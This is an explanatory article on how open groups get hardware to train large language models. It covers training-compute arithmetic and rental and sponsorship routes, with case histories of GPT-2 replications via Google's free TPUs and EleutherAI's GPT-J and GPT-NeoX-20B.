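# Compute access and open replication of large language models: who can get the hardware to train them

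## What it takes to train a large language model, and how groups get the hardware

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. It learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. This takes more arithmetic than any single computer can do in a reasonable time, so developers split the work across hundreds or thousands of accelerators, which are chips built to do many of machine learning's calculations at once. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, but Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs).

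The companies behind the best-known models own or rent very many of these chips, and many of them publish little about how they train. Since 2019, students, volunteers, universities, non-profit laboratories and smaller companies have tried to reproduce such models and publish what they made. A few had money, but most depended on chips that others lent, gave or allotted to them. In this field, "compute" means both the amount of calculation a training run needs and the hardware that supplies it. The models these groups managed to train have depended heavily on whose compute they could get, for how long and on what conditions.

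### Replication and openness

Replicating a language model means training a new one that matches it in design and performance. An exact copy is rarely possible. Training starts from random numbers, so even the original developer would get a slightly different model the second time, and developers often keep their training text private. Replicators therefore aim for the same architecture, a similar size, comparable training text and test scores close to the original's.

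Training has two stages, and a replication can aim at either. In pretraining, the model learns general language and knowledge from a huge text collection. Post-training then uses smaller sets of examples and feedback on the model's answers to teach it to follow instructions, to reason at length or to refuse harmful requests. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with the developers of 14 open projects, describes pretraining as the most resource-intensive stage. A shortage of chips usually limits pretraining first.

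How much a replicator has to guess depends on what the original developer released. Marin, a project that trains its models in public view, distinguishes open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from fully open models (Marin's own term is "open source"), which also come with their training code and training data. By this definition, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma 3 are only open-weight, while Marin's models and the Olmo models of the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, are fully open. With only the weights, people can run, study and adapt a model, but they can't retrain it from scratch or check what was in the training data.

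Linåker and colleagues note, however, that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, accepts "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data in place of the data itself. Some releases fall between the two categories. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), for example, the chip maker promised weights, software, training recipes and all the data it has the right to redistribute. That is much more than most companies release, but anyone who wants to repeat the training run would still be missing an unknown amount of data.

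A fully open release removes the guesswork about method. It does nothing about the chips.

### Counting the arithmetic

Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP: single additions or multiplications. (FLOP/s is a rate, the number of such operations per second.) For a standard model, a short rule gives the total to a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

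The parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and a token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is roughly the number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, because the model multiplies each parameter by some input and adds the product to a running sum. Working backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

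Take GPT-3, the model that the American company OpenAI announced in 2020. It has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that keeps a database of training runs, lists GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10²³.

Nvidia's A100, a GPU from the same year, has a peak rate of 312 teraFLOP/s, or 312 trillion operations a second. Training runs reach only a fraction of this peak, called utilisation, because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% utilisation, an A100 performs about 125 trillion useful operations a second, or 4.5 × 10¹⁷ an hour, so training GPT-3 would take about 700,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour). A thousand A100s would finish in 29 days, while eight, the number in a single large server, would take ten years. Each dollar in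 the hourly price of a GPU adds about $700,000 to the cost of the run.

Utilisation of 40% is reasonable but slightly generous for a newcomer. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that Meta reached 38 to 43% when it trained Llama 3.1 on H100s, the generation after the A100. The best-documented public effort, a fully open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, had lower utilisation. Its technical report, *Apertus* (2025), gives 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and around 6 million GPU-hours for the main run, which works out to about 310 teraFLOP/s per chip, a little under a third of the GH200's peak rate. At 30% utilisation, training GPT-3 would take 935,000 GPU-hours instead of 700,000.

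Apertus is also a fair test of the rule. Its developers used 15 trillion tokens, for which the rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 7% below their more detailed estimate. The rule leaves out some of the computation, including the step in which the model compares the tokens of a passage with one another, but an error of that size doesn't matter for most purposes.

Training compute depends on the product of parameters and tokens, so a group with a fixed amount of hardware can train a smaller model on more tokens or a larger one on fewer. The compute used to train GPT-3 would also train a model of 8 billion parameters on about 6.6 trillion tokens. A parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to how much hardware a group had. The number of GPU-hours also depends on the GPU. An H100 has roughly three times the peak rate of an A100, so at the same utilisation, training GPT-3 would take only about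 220,000 H100-hours.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the network and leaves most of the parameters unused. The rule still works if one counts only the active parameters, and *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) uses it for both dense and mixture-of-experts models. The American start-up Arcee built a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token, and trained it on 17 trillion tokens (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026). The rule gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for this model, and using all 400 billion parameters would overstate the compute about thirtyfold.

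### Why GPUs do not simply add up

A thousand GPUs work less than a thousand times as fast as one, so the earlier conversion of 700,000 GPU-hours into a month on a thousand GPUs is only approximate. Below a certain number of GPUs, the training can't be done at all.

Memory sets the minimum number of GPUs. Training commonly stores about 16 bytes per parameter, which cover the parameter itself, its gradient (the correction to it), and running averages of past gradients. For GPT-3, that is 2.8 terabytes, enough to fill 35 of the larger, 80-gigabyte A100s before the model has processed any text. The eight-GPU server with the ten-year run could not start unless its owner moved most of the model in and out of slower memory, which would make the run much longer. Mixture-of-experts models reduce arithmetic but not memory, because the idle parameters must still be stored.

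So developers split the model across many GPUs. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how this was done for Apertus on Alps, a supercomputer at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). Each node, or server, in Alps holds four GPUs, and the team split every layer across those four. It placed successive groups of layers on different nodes, like stages of an assembly line. It then ran many copies of this arrangement in parallel, each on different text, and the copies had to combine their corrections at every step before any could continue.

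All of this traffic runs over the interconnect, the network that joins the accelerators, and past a certain scale the interconnect limits the run more than the chips do. Coles and colleagues call this the "communication wall". Every exchange between chips carries a small fixed delay, regardless of how much data it moves. The delays from thousands of small exchanges add up, so the team bundled them into fewer, larger ones. Working with engineers from Nvidia and HPE, the machine's manufacturer, the team also traced one slowdown to control messages sent in the wrong priority class. After these fixes, 4,096 GPUs ran at about 80% scaling efficiency, doing the work of some 3,300 perfectly coordinated ones. A thousand GPUs scattered over ordinary cloud servers, without a fast network between them, would do far worse with the same methods. This is why Google rents out TPUs in slices, sets of chips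 that share one fast network.

Failures often interrupt large training runs. Even if each GPU failed only once in five years, a cluster of 4,096 would have a failure about every eleven hours, and because the chips work in step, one failure stops them all. Software faults also become more likely as the number of GPUs grows. Coles and colleagues found that a defect in one Nvidia library, which otherwise crashed jobs at start-up only occasionally, made a crash almost certain on thousands of GPUs. Developers therefore save checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model's state, to disk at intervals so that a run can resume after a failure. The Apertus team saved one every 250 steps.

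At the measured speed of 723 tokens per second per GPU, the Swiss project's 4,096 GPUs would get through 15 trillion tokens in 59 days. The technical report's realistic estimate, with overheads, is about 90 days, so the total loss is about a month. That estimate excludes the engineering needed to get the production system working, which was done by a staff that few university groups could match.

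A group with few chips can compensate by training for longer, but only up to a point. Chips and training methods improve quickly, so a long run risks being overtaken by a shorter one started later on better equipment. Epoch AI uses this trade-off, together with the growth of budgets, to estimate how long a frontier run can sensibly last, and suggests that runs may stop getting longer around 2027. Arcee weighed the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Its pretraining took 33 days on Nvidia's new B300 chips. The company told VentureBeat that the previous generation would have needed two to three months, and that competitors would have moved on to new models by then.

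The final run is also only part of the computing a project needs. Developers first train many small models to find out which data, settings and designs work. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a laboratory wants to be sure it has the algorithm right before it commits to an expensive run. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes an update of the Swiss model, gives an allocation of 9 million GPU-hours over the whole project, compared with roughly 2 million in the logged production runs. The smaller figure excludes post-training, evaluation, tests of individual design choices and idle time.

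Mistakes also waste compute. Late in the training of its 32-billion-parameter model, Marin discarded a final phase of 1.07 trillion tokens after finding test questions in the training data and a fault in the way it shuffled the text. That phase took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP by the rule of six, two-thirds of what GPT-3 needed in total. A group whose allocation covers exactly one run would not have the compute to redo such a phase.

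### Ways to get the hardware

Buying chips is the hardest route to pay for. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the price of an AI chip at tens of thousands of dollars in November 2026, with demand still ahead of supply. A thousand chips therefore cost tens of millions, before the network, building, electricity and staff. The owner can start an experiment or repeat a failed one without anyone's permission, but buying makes sense only for an organisation that can keep the chips busy for years. Export controls also make it harder for buyers in some countries to get chips.

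Most groups that pay for their compute rent it, either from a hyperscaler (a very large general cloud company such as Microsoft or Google) or from a neocloud, a newer company that mainly rents out GPUs. The same chip can be rented on quite different terms. Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU consumption options* lists a typical set. On-demand capacity requires no commitment. Customers request chips when they want them and keep them as long as they like, and Google does not take them back, but it also does not guarantee that any will be available. This is usually a minor problem for an afternoon's experiment on a few chips, but a bigger one for a month-long run on a thousand connected chips. Besides money, customers need a quota, which is a limit on how many chips they may request.

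Reserved capacity removes that uncertainty. The provider sets hardware aside for one customer for a fixed period, at a lower hourly price than on-demand, and Google recommends it for long training jobs. The customer signs a spending commitment and takes on the risk of delay. If the data isn't ready or the code doesn't work in the first week, the reserved period keeps running. An established company can absorb that risk, but a volunteer group with no legal entity and no credit history may not be able to sign at all. Google has also offered blocks of up to seven days without an advance reservation, which is long enough to adapt an existing model but too short to train a model like GPT-3 on a thousand A100s.

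Preemptible or spot capacity is hardware the provider has left over. It costs much less than on-demand hardware and has no limit on how long a job may run, but the provider can take it back at any time. Users therefore need training software that saves its state often, restarts by itself and preferably can continue on fewer chips, as Marin had to when Google's spare TPUs ran short. Google lists pretraining among the suitable uses, provided the job tolerates interruptions.

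The two remaining routes depend on eligibility rather than money. Governments own supercomputers and give out time on them, often free or heavily subsidised. BigScience, an international collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, trained its model BLOOM this way on the French machine Jean Zay, and Apertus came out of a national programme run by two Swiss federal universities with CSCS. Applicants generally need a post at a recognised institution and a written proposal, and they have to wait for a decision. If accepted, they get a fixed number of hours on a machine designed for other purposes. Alps, where Apertus was trained, also serves climate and weather research, and Coles and colleagues found that other users' jobs on the shared storage system slowed their training.

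Sponsorship is less formal. A company, a state or a donor gives hardware time to a group it wants to support. The best-known standing scheme is Google's TPU Research Cloud, called TensorFlow Research Cloud until 2021, which gives researchers free access to TPUs. A sponsored group needs a plan that convinces the sponsor, but it doesn't need a budget or, in some cases, a university affiliation. Sponsors' motives include publicity and a larger community of people who know how to program their chips. Sponsors decide how much to give and when to stop, and the group usually has no contract that guarantees continued access. The routes can overlap, since a sponsor may donate time on preemptible chips, which the group can lose in the middle of a run.

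### The range of training runs

Training the largest models today takes several hundred thousand times as much compute as the first of these replications. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, took 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

Among fully open models, Apertus 70B is the largest completed training run with a published compute figure. According to Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the developers have since trained the 70B model on another 2 trillion tokens, which brings its total to about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 55 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for that model, close to the Apertus total, but Nvidia's reservation about data keeps it out of the fully open category. Marin's 535-billion-parameter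 project could exceed both, depending on how many of those parameters are active and how much text it uses. Some open-weight models have used more compute. Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, more than five times the Apertus figure.

Compute estimates for the largest training runs are uncertain. In 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Leading companies rarely disclose their training compute, and Epoch AI finds that compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, so an undisclosed run has very probably exceeded Grok 4's. Where a developer gives no details, Epoch AI infers the compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known figures. The gap is larger for OpenAI's GPT-4.5,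 which has 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in one Epoch AI list and 6.4 × 10²⁵ in another.

The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for the OpenAI and xAI models and the developers' own figure for Apertus. The last column converts each figure to the hardware in the GPT-3 example (a thousand A100s at 40% utilisation) and ignores the losses that come with scale.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 1,000 A100s |
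|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 4 hours |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 29 days |
| Apertus 70B (largest completed fully open run with a published figure) | 2025 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 years |
| Grok 4 (largest known run as of 2026) | 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | about 130 years |

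## GPT-2 in 2019: a student with free Google chips

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-2 could write a page or more of coherent text, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it would release only a much smaller version, without its training data or training code. It wrote that some researchers could reproduce the result, but that its decision would limit how many organisations might do so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

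One obstacle was the hardware. According to OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI trained GPT-2 for a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices, at a cost of about $43,000 (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Google had been lending TPUs to researchers for free since 2017, through the TensorFlow Research Cloud (TFRC).

### Leahy's run

Connor Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning in his free time. He had no funding and had never worked with TPUs. His *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) puts the work at about 200 hours, most of it in April and May of that year.

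TFRC first gave him several single TPUs, which he tried to combine into one training machine. Google's documentation described a way to do this, but his program crashed as soon as he used two. After hours of searching, he looked at Google's source code and found that nobody had written the feature. A pod, whose TPUs Google had already joined by a fast network, did work. Whenever he ran short of compute, he mentioned it to the TFRC team, and to his surprise they usually gave him what he asked for. They gave him a full v2-256 pod and, another time, a preemptible v3-512 pod. Here v2 and v3 are generations of TPU, and the second number counts processor cores, of which each device has eight.

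The v3-512 pod had 64 devices, twice as many as OpenAI had used. Leahy trained his 1.5-billion-parameter model on it for around a week, with interruptions. At $8 per device per hour, the price Karpathy used in his estimate, a full week on that pod would have cost about $86,000. Leahy paid €600 to €800 for other cloud services, mostly to download and process the training text.

Even with this much hardware, Leahy ran short of memory. The usual training method, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. At 16 bytes per parameter, a model of GPT-2's size needs about 24 gigabytes, and a TPU v3 core has only 16 gigabytes. In the simplest setup, every core in a pod holds a complete copy of the model and works on different text, so adding cores speeds up training but doesn't make more room for the model. Leahy could not fit the model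 and Adam into memory even with 16-bit numbers, and he could not work out how OpenAI had done it. He switched to Adafactor, which stores only a compressed summary of the squared gradients and can omit the average of recent gradients.

Before he had tested his model properly, Leahy announced that he had replicated GPT-2. He admits in an *Addendum* that he had let training text leak into his test text, and that the samples he published came from a version only halfway through training. OpenAI then helped him measure the model. The scores below are perplexities, which measure how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better.

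| Test text | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |

Leahy doubted that his model wrote even as well as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He blamed his training settings and thought the faults would be easy to fix. But in the notes to his code, *GPT2*, he writes that he could not match the original's performance and never found a bug that explained why.

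Adafactor may have been part of the problem. Another TFRC user trained the smallest GPT-2 in 2020. The user's write-up, *How I (almost) replicated OpenAI's GPT-2 (124M version)*, reports perplexities about five points worse with Adafactor than with a variant of Adam, possibly because of how the user had configured Adafactor. Five points on a small model is far less than the gaps in the table, so other differences probably mattered more. For example, OpenAI had not published its learning rates, and Leahy was unsure how it had used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

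### Whether to release it

Leahy had planned to publish the model on 1 July 2019 unless someone convinced him not to. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong named after one of his essays, quotes his account of what followed. He learned a good deal about the risks from an hour-long conversation with three OpenAI researchers, but they did not change his mind. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, persuaded him not to publish. Shlegeris argued that someone will eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers need to be used to delaying releases over safety concerns, and to respecting others who do so, even when the concerns turn out to be wrong.

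So Leahy kept the model private. He also thought that others could save compute by continuing to train from his weights, even if the model wrote poorly. One commenter on LessWrong called the gesture purely symbolic and suspected that attention from high-status people was much of what persuaded him. The post's author replied that Leahy had still intended to publish after his hour with OpenAI, which doesn't fit that explanation well.

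### OpenGPT-2

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published a more successful copy in August 2019. They had no previous experience with language models either. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues estimate that the cloud compute used for training was worth about $50,000, and they thank TFRC for providing it.

They started from the code of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and left its training settings largely unchanged. For the training text, they followed OpenAI's method of collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They removed near-duplicates and very short documents, and published the result as OpenWebText. Their model's perplexities were similar to GPT-2's on most test sets.

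Like the Brown students, Leahy had gathered his text from Reddit links. He also had the same sponsor and used at least as much hardware as OpenAI. The most likely reason for the difference is that the Brown students inherited working settings from Grover, whose developers had already run the experiments that a newcomer would otherwise have to run.

Gokaslan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Leahy about release. They argued that if two students could copy GPT-2, a great many other people could too, so withholding the model gave little protection. They also argued that large language models were the best tools for detecting text that similar models had written.

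OpenAI's position was shifting. In *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, published that August, the company said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) accepted in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that secrecy was no longer workable, because OpenAI had already described the model and motivated people could reproduce it. OpenAI published the full model in November as the last step of a staged release, and reported in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

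### The terms of Google's scheme

Google announced TFRC in May 2017 with 1,000 TPU devices. In *Introducing the TensorFlow Research Cloud*, product manager Zak Stone promised selected applicants limited free compute time. Applicants did not need a university post, and Stone especially encouraged people from non-traditional backgrounds to apply. In return, Google expected recipients to publish their work, if only as code or a blog post, and to send detailed feedback on the hardware.

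The terms have changed little under the scheme's present name, TPU Research Cloud. According to Google's *FAQ*, anyone can apply, and approved applicants get a temporary quota of free TPUs. They must follow Google's AI principles, a condition that Stone's announcement did not include. Google charges them for everything else, mainly storage and the ordinary virtual machines that control the TPUs. These costs are usually small, but they can surprise a beginner. The TFRC user who trained the smallest GPT-2 ran up about $100 in a few days for storing log files that the pod produced automatically, though leftover free Google credits kept this from being a serious problem.

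That user was 17 and had no school diploma. The student already had five separate TPUs when they emailed the TFRC team to ask for a pod, and the team replied the next day with a preemptible 128-core v3 pod for seven days. The student had wanted to train the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but OpenAI had needed a week on 256 cores, so half as many would have taken two weeks at the same speed. They trained the 124-million-parameter version instead. Even then, OpenAI's full schedule of 800,000 steps would have taken almost the whole week, so the student stopped each run at about 100,000 steps, or 20 hours. The best run reached a perplexity of about 21, compared with 17 for OpenAI's version.

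Few other providers would have lent a teenager or an undergraduate a machine like this based on an email. Leahy says TFRC did not ask him for formal qualifications or a formal application.

The same informality makes the grants hard to predict. Leahy's larger pod had four times as many cores as the 17-year-old's, and neither account includes a rule that would explain the difference. In *GPT2-ML*, Zhang (2019) reports training a 1.5-billion-parameter Chinese GPT-2 on a 256-core pod from the same scheme. Leahy got his pods by asking repeatedly, which favours people who know that asking works and are confident enough to ask. Such accounts don't show how many people Google turned down, because only successful applicants had a model to write about.

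Because Google chose who could use TFRC, it also had some influence over a decision that OpenAI had tried to make alone. OpenAI's plan would work only if few outsiders could train a model of this size, and TFRC enabled at least two groups of students to do so. Google may not have intended this. Gokaslan and colleagues state that Google's support did not mean it endorsed their views.

Google had commercial reasons to be generous. It presented the free scheme together with the TPUs it was about to rent to paying customers. Most researchers were used to Nvidia's GPUs, and a cloud company can't earn much from a new kind of chip if nobody knows how to program it. TWiT's *Machine Learning for Everyone* (2017), a report from the week of the launch, described the aim as raising interest in machine learning and eventually increasing use of Google's cloud. Companies that wanted to keep their results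 private had to apply to a separate programme, so the free scheme did not undercut sales to them. Google also benefited from Leahy's reports of the faults he found, which amounted to several weeks of free testing. Preemptible pods, which run on spare capacity, probably cost Google little to provide.

The scheme later supplied EleutherAI, a volunteer group that Leahy co-founded, and it still supports projects such as Marin.

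### How cheap GPT-2 has become

Training a model as good as GPT-2 no longer requires a sponsor. In January 2026, Karpathy did it in 3.04 hours for about $73 on a single rented server with eight H100s. He used nanochat, his small open-source program for training language models. Its first version took about 12 hours and cost roughly $290, according to Willison's *nanochat*. Karpathy estimates that the cost of matching GPT-2 has fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

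The training time on nanochat's *Leaderboard* fell further to 2.02 hours in early March 2026, mainly because of better training text from Nvidia, and to 1.80 hours on 9 March. An AI system that Karpathy had left to run experiments on a smaller model by itself produced the changes behind the second drop. RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects, lists a time of 1.65 hours on 14 March. At the $24 an hour Karpathy paid in January, that run would cost about $40, roughly a thousandth of the original cost.

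These figures cover only the final run, not data preparation or the experiments that made the run so fast. "As good as GPT-2" here means only a higher combined score on 22 tests. The score varies by chance, and when Karpathy repeated the 2.02-hour run seven times, three of the models scored below GPT-2.

In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy credits the savings to better chips, software, algorithms and data. The January run took 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/44 of Epoch AI's estimate for the original, so better algorithms and data account for a factor of roughly 44. The remaining factor of roughly 13 comes from cheaper arithmetic, thanks to faster chips and software that makes fuller use of them.

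Leading companies benefit from the same improvements, but they use them to train better models instead of cheaper copies of old ones. The price of arithmetic fell 13-fold over seven years, or about 1.4-fold a year, while the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. On these figures, the cost of a frontier run more than triples every year. At the January run's cost per operation, a run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $840 million.

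In 2019 a free compute grant was still just enough to train a frontier model. A year later, GPT-3 took about 160 times as much compute as GPT-2. At the speed of OpenAI's GPT-2 run, training GPT-3 on Leahy's larger pod would have taken more than a year and a half.

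## GPT-3: EleutherAI's attempt and Meta's

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 but did not release the model. Outsiders could send text to it through a paid online service, and only Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI, held a licence to the model itself. Two groups openly set out to replicate it: EleutherAI, a collective of volunteers who met on the chat platform Discord, and the AI research division of Meta, Facebook's owner. Both trained their largest models on Nvidia A100s in the winter of 2021–22. Meta had ten times as many of these chips and finished a model the size of GPT-3. EleutherAI's model had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3.

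### Free TPUs and the two-year estimate

EleutherAI started in July 2020 as a joke. Connor Leahy, who had tried to copy GPT-2 the year before, suggested on a machine-learning chat server that someone should replicate GPT-3, and a few members took him seriously. He founded a separate server for the project with Leo Gao and Sid Black. Leahy still had access to Google's free TPUs. EleutherAI (2021) recalls in a first-anniversary post that the members didn't expect to get very far, but had nothing better to do at the height of the pandemic.

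EleutherAI's first calculations were promising. *Onboarding*, an early planning document, starts from OpenAI's figure of 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days for GPT-3. A petaFLOP/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, so the total is the same 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP that the rule of six gives. The planners had in mind a pod of 2,048 TPU cores with a peak rate of 107.5 petaFLOP/s, which would have trained GPT-3 in 34 days at perfect utilisation. They also hoped to train a model with a trillion parameters, which they calculated would take 192 days.

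By January 2021 they had given up on this plan. The team had concluded, VentureBeat reported, that its free TPUs could not train a GPT-3-sized model in under two years. That estimate gives an upper limit on the compute they could really count on:

3,640 petaFLOP/s-days ÷ 730 days ≈ 5 petaFLOP/s

This is less than 5% of the peak rate of the pod in the plan, and about what 40 A100s deliver at 40% utilisation. Part of the gap probably came from Google's terms, since Google lent its large pods free for short periods and could take them back. The group's software also wasted some of the hardware's capacity. To split a large model across TPUs, the volunteers had to use a poorly documented Google library called Mesh TensorFlow. They wrote in their planning document that they were getting less speed from it than an expert had told them to expect, and that their practice copies of GPT-2 were learning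 less well than they should.

### The arrangement with CoreWeave

On 2 January 2021, EleutherAI announced that CoreWeave would give it the GPUs to train a model on the scale of GPT-3. CoreWeave was then an American cryptocurrency miner that also rented out GPUs for computer graphics and machine learning. Neither would pay the other. In return for the GPUs, EleutherAI promised to thank CoreWeave "very loudly", to publish the weights for anyone to use, and to make a smaller version that would be cheaper to run. It had already planned to do the last two.

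CoreWeave wanted a model that its own customers could use, according to VentureBeat. Stella Biderman, one of the project's leaders, told EleutherAI's members that the company also hoped to break Microsoft's monopoly. Ben Cottier (2022), in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study for the think tank Rethink Priorities, writes that CoreWeave was starting up its cloud business and wanted the project to test its hardware and teach it what customers need to train large language models. When the model came out, CoreWeave and a partner sold access to it through a service called GooseAI. In its announcement, CoreWeave advertised prices up to 70% below OpenAI's and invited readers to rent its GPUs.

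EleutherAI's members wanted researchers outside the large companies to be able to study a model like GPT-3, above all for work on AI safety. Using GPUs also meant they no longer needed Mesh TensorFlow. They started a new codebase, GPT-NeoX, based on Nvidia's Megatron and Microsoft's DeepSpeed, two open-source tools for large training runs.

The TPUs were still useful for smaller models. The volunteers had spent months assembling the Pile, 825 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, because OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text. They used it to train two models called GPT-Neo, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. They thought of the models as practice and left them on their hard drives for months before releasing them in March 2021. To the volunteers' surprise, people downloaded the models more than 100,000 times.

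### The GPU shortage of 2021

Leahy's team had hoped to deliver its version of GPT-3 as early as August 2021. By July the code was ready for a model of 175 billion parameters, but the hardware wasn't, which EleutherAI attributed to a global GPU shortage.

The pandemic contributed to the shortage by raising demand for computers and games consoles while disrupting factories and shipping. Chip makers could not expand quickly because a new plant takes years to build. Rising cryptocurrency prices also led miners to buy up graphics cards, but they mostly wanted gaming cards, so the general lack of manufacturing capacity and components probably did more to delay a cluster of A100s, which are data-centre chips. EleutherAI later blamed months of shipping delays. Leahy called the shortage "brutal" and reminded people who kept asking for a date that the members all had day jobs.

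While they waited, the volunteers used their spare TPUs to train a larger model. At 5 petaFLOP/s, the highest speed their two-year estimate allowed, they could train a model with 6 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, the number used for GPT-3, in 25 days. Ben Wang and others wrote new training software in JAX, a Google programming library that gave them far less trouble than Mesh TensorFlow. The resulting model, GPT-J, came out in June 2021, about a year after the GPT-3 paper. It was trained on free hardware and performed about as well as the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, one of OpenAI's smaller GPT-3 models.

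### GPT-NeoX-20B

CoreWeave finished the cluster in the second half of 2021. It had 96 GPUs, in 12 servers of eight A100s each, connected by InfiniBand, a fast network. None of the volunteers had used InfiniBand before, and they needed two weeks of trial and error to get acceptable speed. They also wanted to keep every checkpoint but started the run without enough disk space, so they decided to move old checkpoints to other storage by hand. They forgot more than once, and the run crashed each time.

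*GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) reports 1,830 hours of training, or 76 days. The model trained for 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, or 472 billion tokens in total (EleutherAI's blog gives a round figure of 400 billion). The rule of six puts the training compute at 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, 18% of GPT-3's.

The reported speed, 117 teraFLOP/s per GPU, implies a higher total of 7.4 × 10²² FLOP. The published settings explain most of the difference. To save memory, the software discarded the network's intermediate results and recalculated them when needed, which raised the work per token from about six operations per parameter to eight. The GPUs ran at 37.5% of their peak rate, or about 29% excluding the repeated work.

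Tests and preparation took the equivalent of another 920 hours, bringing the total to 264,000 GPU-hours. CoreWeave's gift was worth about $770,000 at Google Cloud's 2022 list price for an A100, $2.93 per GPU-hour.

EleutherAI published the weights in February 2022, when no larger model of its type was available for anyone to download. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly without worked examples. OpenAI never confirmed the sizes of the GPT-3 versions it sold, so those sizes are estimates.

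| Test | GPT-J (6B) | GPT-3 Curie (about 6.7B) | GPT-NeoX-20B | GPT-3 Davinci (about 175B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 68.3 | 69.3 | 72.0 | 75.2 |
| HellaSwag (most plausible continuation) | 51.8 | 50.5 | 53.5 | 59.2 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 34.0 | 33.4 | 38.0 | 43.5 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 17.0 | 19.6 | 25.9 | 40.9 |
| Two-digit subtraction | 21.6 | 7.6 | 68.0 | 58.0 |
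| Three-digit addition | 8.8 | 0.3 | 9.9 | 34.2 |

On most tests, GPT-NeoX-20B scores between the mid-sized and full-size GPT-3. Arithmetic aside, it is furthest behind the full-size GPT-3 in general knowledge, which depends heavily on a model's size. The arithmetic scores are erratic, and Black and colleagues warn that they may reflect how often particular sums appear in the training text. CoreWeave announced that the model outperformed its peers, but left the full-size GPT-3 out of its comparison.

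The lack of compute also affected the model's quality. The team did not have enough to test different settings at full scale, so it chose a learning rate between those OpenAI had published for models of 13 and 175 billion parameters. Leahy had no such figures to work from for GPT-2. Black and colleagues think their settings were almost certainly not the best. They also found a small coding error when the run was too far along to restart, though later experiments suggested it did no harm. They could not afford to pay OpenAI to run GPT-3 on the version of the tests that includes worked examples.

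### Why the group stopped at 20 billion

The cluster's 96 GPUs had 3.8 terabytes of memory, enough for the roughly 2.8 terabytes needed to train GPT-3. The obstacle was time, because at the speed of the actual run, training GPT-3 would have taken about 14 months, and the volunteers had already waited most of a year for the GPUs. Cottier, who corresponded with Black and Biderman, attributes the failure to replicate GPT-3 to limited access to GPUs, because of both CoreWeave's budget and the shortage.

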